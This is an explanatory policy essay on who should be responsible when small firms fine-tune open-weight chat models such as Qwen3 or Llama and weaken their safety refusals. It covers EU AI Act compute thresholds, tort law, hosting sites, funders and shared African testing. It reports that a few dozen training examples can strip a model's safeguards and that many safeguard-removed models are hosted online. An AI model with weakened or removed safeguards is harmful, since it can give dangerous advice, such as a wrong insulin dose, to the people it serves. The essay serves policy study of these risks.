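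Model makers are far fewer than the firms that modify their models, and they have more money and expertise. Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could require model makers to test the effects of likely modifications, share information about a model's limits, check who their customers are, monitor fine-tuning, and restrict or forbid risky changes. They concede that many of these duties would be impractical for open-weight models, whose makers cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies.

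Before releasing each new chat model, a maker such as Alibaba could fine-tune it on a few ordinary datasets, count its refusals before and after fine-tuning, and publish the results. Small firms could then choose a model that keeps most of its refusals. The testing would cost very little compared with training the model.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes a related test in which OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss for malicious tasks before deciding to release it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. But OpenAI was testing what a determined attacker could do with the model, not whether fine-tuning it on appointment messages would weaken its refusals.

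Makers could also try to build refusals that survive fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues want more investment in such methods, but acknowledge criticism that the methods either damage useful abilities or fail under attack. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. Preserving refusals when a clinic fine-tunes on harmless data may be easier, because the clinic isn't trying to remove them.

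A country like Kenya would struggle to enforce a duty on model makers. It could pass a law requiring Alibaba to publish the results of a fine-tuning test, but if Alibaba ignored it, the obvious penalty would be to block downloads of Qwen, which would hurt Kenyan firms more than Alibaba. Kenya would benefit more if China or the EU imposed the duty, because anyone can read published results. However, neither has much reason to require a test in Swahili, let alone in a smaller language such as Acholi.

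Placing duties only on model makers would leave a loophole. Williams and colleagues point out that a company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent company to do. Strict duties might also lead some makers to forbid all modification, which would leave a Ugandan non-profit without a model to adapt.

### Tort law and voluntary guidance

Tort law needs no inspectors and doesn't require legislators to predict every danger. After a harm occurs, a court asks whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. But the injured person usually knows much less than the developer about how the model works, so carelessness and causation are hard to prove. Courts also develop the law slowly, which weakens the incentive to prevent harm.

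Williams and colleagues briefly mention a reform that would help, which is to presume that the developer is responsible. In the case of the diabetic woman in Nairobi who took a double dose of insulin, the clinic might then have to show that its fine-tuning did not cause the bad advice. The clinic is better placed to show this because it has the modified weights and can download the original model again.

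A presumption would not make it easier to sue a model maker abroad, and a licence indemnity might still leave the clinic paying the damages. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive already makes those who deploy modified models liable under product law, but both this rule and the presumption help a victim only if somebody can pay.

Guidance is the cheapest option for a government with few staff. Williams and colleagues would advise firms to modify only models whose makers provide technical documentation and accept incident reports, and to reassess any modification they suspect raises risk. They would advise makers to recommend tests for modified models and to warn firms whose changes appear dangerous. Alibaba could recommend tests, but it can't warn a clinic if it doesn't know the clinic is using its model.

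Guidance can also make tort law work better, because courts may use it to decide what counts as reasonable care. If the Kenyan government published a two-page guide that said to run a specific Swahili test after every fine-tuning, a patient's lawyer could ask why the clinic hadn't run it.

### Who would fall under the combined proposal

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and making any regulation of model makers cover the risks of modification. They would add duties for firms that modify models only if these measures prove insufficient. In their sketch, the duties would apply only to a firm that had modified an already regulated model. The firm must also have either significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or had some other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register and show that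 the risk was acceptable or under control.

The proposal probably wouldn't cover the clinic, since it is designed around rules for powerful models and the clinic uses a small one. Even if the rules covered its model, a clinic that checked its refusals, found a drop and launched anyway would have to register, while one that never checked would not, because it would not have altered them knowingly. Launching after finding a drop may deserve scrutiny, but the test would give firms a reason not to check.

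A warning from the model maker could reduce this problem, because Williams and colleagues count such a warning as a reason to believe that a change is risky. If Alibaba warned that ordinary fine-tuning can seriously weaken refusals, a clinic could no longer avoid the duty by not testing. But a single sentence on a model page would then place duties on thousands of firms while requiring almost nothing of Alibaba. A fairer rule would require the maker to supply a usable test with the warning.

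### The European Commission's one-third threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can take on a model maker's duties, because fine-tuning can produce a new model. The Act does not specify when the firm becomes that model's "provider", its term for whoever is legally responsible for the model. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July, a firm becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The main indication of such a change is that the firm used more than a third as much computing to modify the model as was used to train the original.

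A common formula for estimating training compute is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The six consists of about two operations per weight to predict each token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

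The table compares this threshold with two fine-tuning runs on the same model, assuming 300 tokens per example and one pass through the data. The larger run uses as many examples as Nigeria's N-ATLaS.

| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Three times |
| The Commission's threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | – |
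| 918,000 examples | 275 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | About one 18,000th |
| 1,600 examples | 480,000 | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | About one ten-millionth |

The smallest run matches the size that weakened refusals in most of Cao and colleagues' experiments. The clinic would need about 17 billion examples to cross the threshold. Training on that many would cost roughly $670,000, assuming chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $4 an hour.

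When a firm cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original training took, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations. Training on the clinic's 1,600 examples would still take less than a millionth of that.

The Commission measures computing because it expects a firm that uses this much to change the model enough for regulators and other companies to need new documentation, and to use enough data to raise copyright questions. The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning takes more computing on a larger model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

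But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether it still refuses harmful requests. Gomes, writing about deliberate removal of safeguards, calls this a "regulatory blind spot" because the removal takes negligible computing. Accidental damage takes just as little. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to catch training on 1,600 general instructions would also catch training on 1,600 medical exam questions, which did no damage in the same experiments. A rule meant to preserve refusals would have to measure how often the modified model refuses harmful requests.

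A firm that crossed the threshold would still not have to test its model's refusals. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data it added. The documentation must cover the testing process and results, but the guidelines require no particular test. If the firm released its version under a free and open-source licence, it would be exempt from most of the documentation duty.

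The AI Act normally requires makers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, but it exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk. Qwen3's Apache licence appears to qualify. Llama's does not, because the Commission excludes licences that require separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta must therefore give European firms more information about Llama than Alibaba must give them about Qwen3. Both companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. To keep its exemption, Alibaba still has to publish basic information about Qwen3's capabilities and limitations.

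The exemption also frees foreign makers from the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. A country that copied the European rules would therefore lack one of the few practical ways to reach a company like Alibaba.

It is unclear who is responsible for a model when the changes fall below the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that the original maker probably still has to keep the documentation up to date, unless the modifying firm releases the model under its own name. But the Act does not require the modifying firm to tell the maker what it changed. Orrick recommends that makers use contracts to demand reports, audit rights and compensation for fines, but warns that such terms could make an open-weight model lose its open-source exemption.

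The one-third threshold still appears to be in force. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and explains that most fine-tuning will not make a firm a provider. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act, and none concerns firms that modify models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has also issued answers on how duties may shift when another company modifies a model, and these answers may refine the details. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

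However, they do guide enforcement, which has begun. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties.

A European clinic could have duties as the provider of a finished AI *system*, even if it is not the provider of the model. If its assistant counted as high-risk, the clinic would have to meet the Act's stricter requirements, which Mayer Brown says now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. None of this applies to a clinic that serves only people in Kenya. But governments that borrow from European law, as the drafters of Kenya's bill did, should not expect the one-third threshold to protect refusals.

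### Responsibility that follows control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes instead in *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, that whoever controls a choice should be responsible for it. Model makers control training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. Hosting sites control what they display about a model's origin and which files they check. Product builders decide what data and tools a system can reach, when a person must approve its actions, and what it records. He holds users responsible for deliberate misuse. Several parties can share responsibility for one incident, because each had a separate chance to prevent it.

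Buytaert compares dividing responsibility for AI safety with road safety. Governments set standards for cars, manufacturers certify that their cars meet them, and drivers must pass a test. In some American states, a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts somebody.

On this principle, the clinic is responsible for its training data, its decision to launch and whether a nurse reviews risky answers. Alibaba is responsible for how fragile the model's refusals were and for what it told people about them. A maker can't escape responsibility by arguing that it no longer controls the weights, because it chose to release them.

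The main difficulty is that a firm can control a model without noticing damage to its safeguards. Williams and colleagues write that firms that modify a model may degrade its safeguards without realising it, and often know little about how the maker built it. Blaming the clinic simply because it held the weights would ignore that its assistant seemed to work normally after the clinic unknowingly weakened the safeguards.

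But holding the weights also lets the clinic look for the damage. It can put the same questions to the original model and to its own copy. Alibaba can't do this because it doesn't have the clinic's copy. Williams and colleagues suggest that firms with access to the weights may be better able to find and reduce risks than firms that fine-tune through a maker's servers. A basic check is also cheap, so once somebody has warned the clinic, not knowing about the damage is a weak excuse in Swahili, where public tests exist. The excuse is stronger in Acholi, because the clinic would first have to create a test.

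Whoever controls the information the clinic needs should therefore bear some responsibility too. Buytaert's account of Drupal supports this. The project is not responsible for what people publish on their websites, but when somebody privately reports a security flaw, its security team keeps it confidential until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade. Alibaba could publish similar advisories about fine-tuning.

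Assigning responsibility according to who has control does not settle every case, though. Alibaba and the clinic may both be responsible, and this approach doesn't determine how much each should pay. A Kenyan court may also lack authority over Alibaba.

### Hosting sites, funders and public buyers

Some organisations could encourage testing without waiting for a new law. On every chat model's page, Hugging Face could show a warning about fine-tuning and link to a test. It could also add a standard field where developers report refusals before and after fine-tuning. Both measures would reach firms in countries with no AI regulator. Williams and colleagues leave hosting sites mostly to future research, but suggest governments could encourage these sites to adopt guidance on modified models.

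A hosting site has no influence over a fine-tuned version that a firm keeps private, as the clinic would. Hugging Face also does not require models to refuse harmful requests, and Özcan and colleagues report that it hosts thousands of versions whose makers deliberately removed every safeguard.

Funders can act earlier, before a project's budget is set. The foundation and the public research funder that paid for Sunflower could have set aside money for a harm test in several Ugandan languages and asked Sunbird to publish the results. This needs no legislation, and the non-profit doesn't have to find the money itself. It wouldn't apply to a start-up funded by subscriptions, although an investor could ask for the same test.

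Public buyers are perhaps in the strongest position. A health ministry, like a hospital, can make payment conditional on a test in its patients' languages. Checking one supplier takes far fewer people than supervising a whole industry, and the model maker's location doesn't matter because the ministry's contract is with the local firm. Williams and colleagues mention US government purchasing guidance as a possible model for voluntary guidance on modified models.

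However, a ministry eager to announce a new service may not want to hear that it is unsafe. Uganda's ICT ministry promoted Sunflower for health questions, although nobody had published a harm test. A separate body should therefore set the test and read the results, but a small country may not be able to afford such a body.

### Shared testing and African safety research

Neighbouring countries could share the work. Swahili is spoken in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and eastern Congo, so one set of test requests and one group of trained readers could serve all four, with some local additions. Brookings recommends that African researchers form safety networks and set up organisations with standard policies for evaluating models. It suggests that the African Union could promote joint research, and that evaluation teams that reflect the continent's languages could develop specialist expertise that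 model makers need.

A shared body could stop a launch only if governments gave it the power. But national regulators and public buyers could require its test instead of each writing their own. The body could also keep some of the test requests unpublished.

Supporters of open models argue that open weights let outside researchers examine a model, test it in languages the maker ignored, and fine-tune it to be safer, without asking the maker's permission each time. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, told Brookings that requests for access to models often meet with scepticism.

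Brookings itself mostly stresses the limits of this argument. African researchers still depend on choices made elsewhere, because companies can change their minds about what to release and governments may restrict exports. Both concerns apply more to future models than to Qwen3 or Llama 3.1, since researchers who have those weights can keep using them.

Computing power is another obstacle. In a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, only 1% had GPUs on their own premises. Another 4% paid for cloud access, but most could afford only about $1,000 a month, enough for roughly two hours a day on an older A100 chip. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online services with tight limits. That rules out training large models. But one before-and-after check of a small assistant takes only about two hours on an A100, so a shared testing body with a few chips could test many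 products.

Money for staff may be harder to find than chips. Safety made up only 2% of AI research worldwide between 2017 and 2022, and most AI funding in Africa appears to go to health, farming and education. Brookings therefore advises safety researchers to apply for development money by explaining how unsafe models could undermine projects in those fields. A funder of a maternal health chatbot might well accept that argument.

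### The case against restricting releases

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks a government could make people less safe if it stopped companies from releasing open-weight models on the grounds that nobody can repair them once downloaded. If governments restricted these models without providing a supervised alternative, some users would turn to unofficial copies or suppliers outside the restricting countries, which regulators can monitor less closely. Others would have to send their data to foreign cloud companies.

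Access to those companies' chips is very uneven. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. China and the United States had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so adapting a small open one may be their only way to get a model that works in local languages and runs on local machines.

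The evidence that restrictions drive use underground is indirect. Gomes mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Neither shows whether a Ugandan non-profit would use a closed model, keep working with the old Qwen, or give up if Alibaba stopped releasing weights.

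Gomes also points out that fine-tuning can weaken closed models. But their makers can add protection on their own servers, as OpenAI appears to have done, so closed models have the advantage on this risk.

As an alternative to restriction, Gomes proposes hardware safeguards, such as chips that can prove which training they have run and limits on unverified computing. These might help with very large training runs, but they would be much harder to apply to the clinic, which could fine-tune a small model on a laptop in little more than an hour.

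Buytaert would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or something comparable, and expressly excludes ordinary product failure, fraud and abuse. A chatbot that gives patients wrong doses would therefore never justify withholding a model. That seems right for a small model like Qwen3-8B, because withholding it would take useful services away from many people to prevent a fault that firms can often find and repair.

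### Reports of actual harm

These proposals assume that small firms' modified models hurt people, or soon will. Williams and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that verifiable examples of modifying firms causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce". Their closest examples involve image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which people have modified to make more realistic deepfakes. The press has reported on deepfakes used for pornography and disinformation, but Williams and colleagues don't know whether modified models produced those deepfakes.

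They suggest the scarcity arises because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm, and because journalists tend to cover the misuse of an AI system without asking whether someone had modified the model.

An injury like that of the diabetic woman in Nairobi could go unrecorded. Her family would have to connect her collapse with the chatbot, keep the message and complain to somebody. That person would have to discover that the assistant ran on a fine-tuned model, obtain the original and fine-tuned versions, and compare their answers. If each such injury had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being confirmed, a rate invented for illustration, the chance of having no confirmed case after 1,000 injuries would still be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

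The scarcity of reports is still some evidence that fine-tuned assistants don't often cause deaths or large frauds, since journalists would probably have noticed some of the damage, even without identifying its cause. A dozen poisonings among users of one farming app would be hard to miss, but isolated wrong doses could easily go unnoticed if they were spread over many services and languages. It may also be that refusals often weaken but few people get hurt, because most users ask ordinary questions and some ignore bad advice.

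This uncertainty matters because Williams and colleagues recommend that governments watch for harm from modified models before placing duties on the firms that modify them. That is a reasonable way to avoid burdening small firms unnecessarily, provided somebody investigates incidents. Where nobody does, the evidence needed to trigger the duties may never appear, even if many people are hurt.

Collecting this evidence would not require a large regulator. A firm could keep its conversation logs for a limited period, record which model and version it started from, and save each set of weights it deploys. A health ministry or university could take complaints. An investigator could then compare the firm's copy with the original model.
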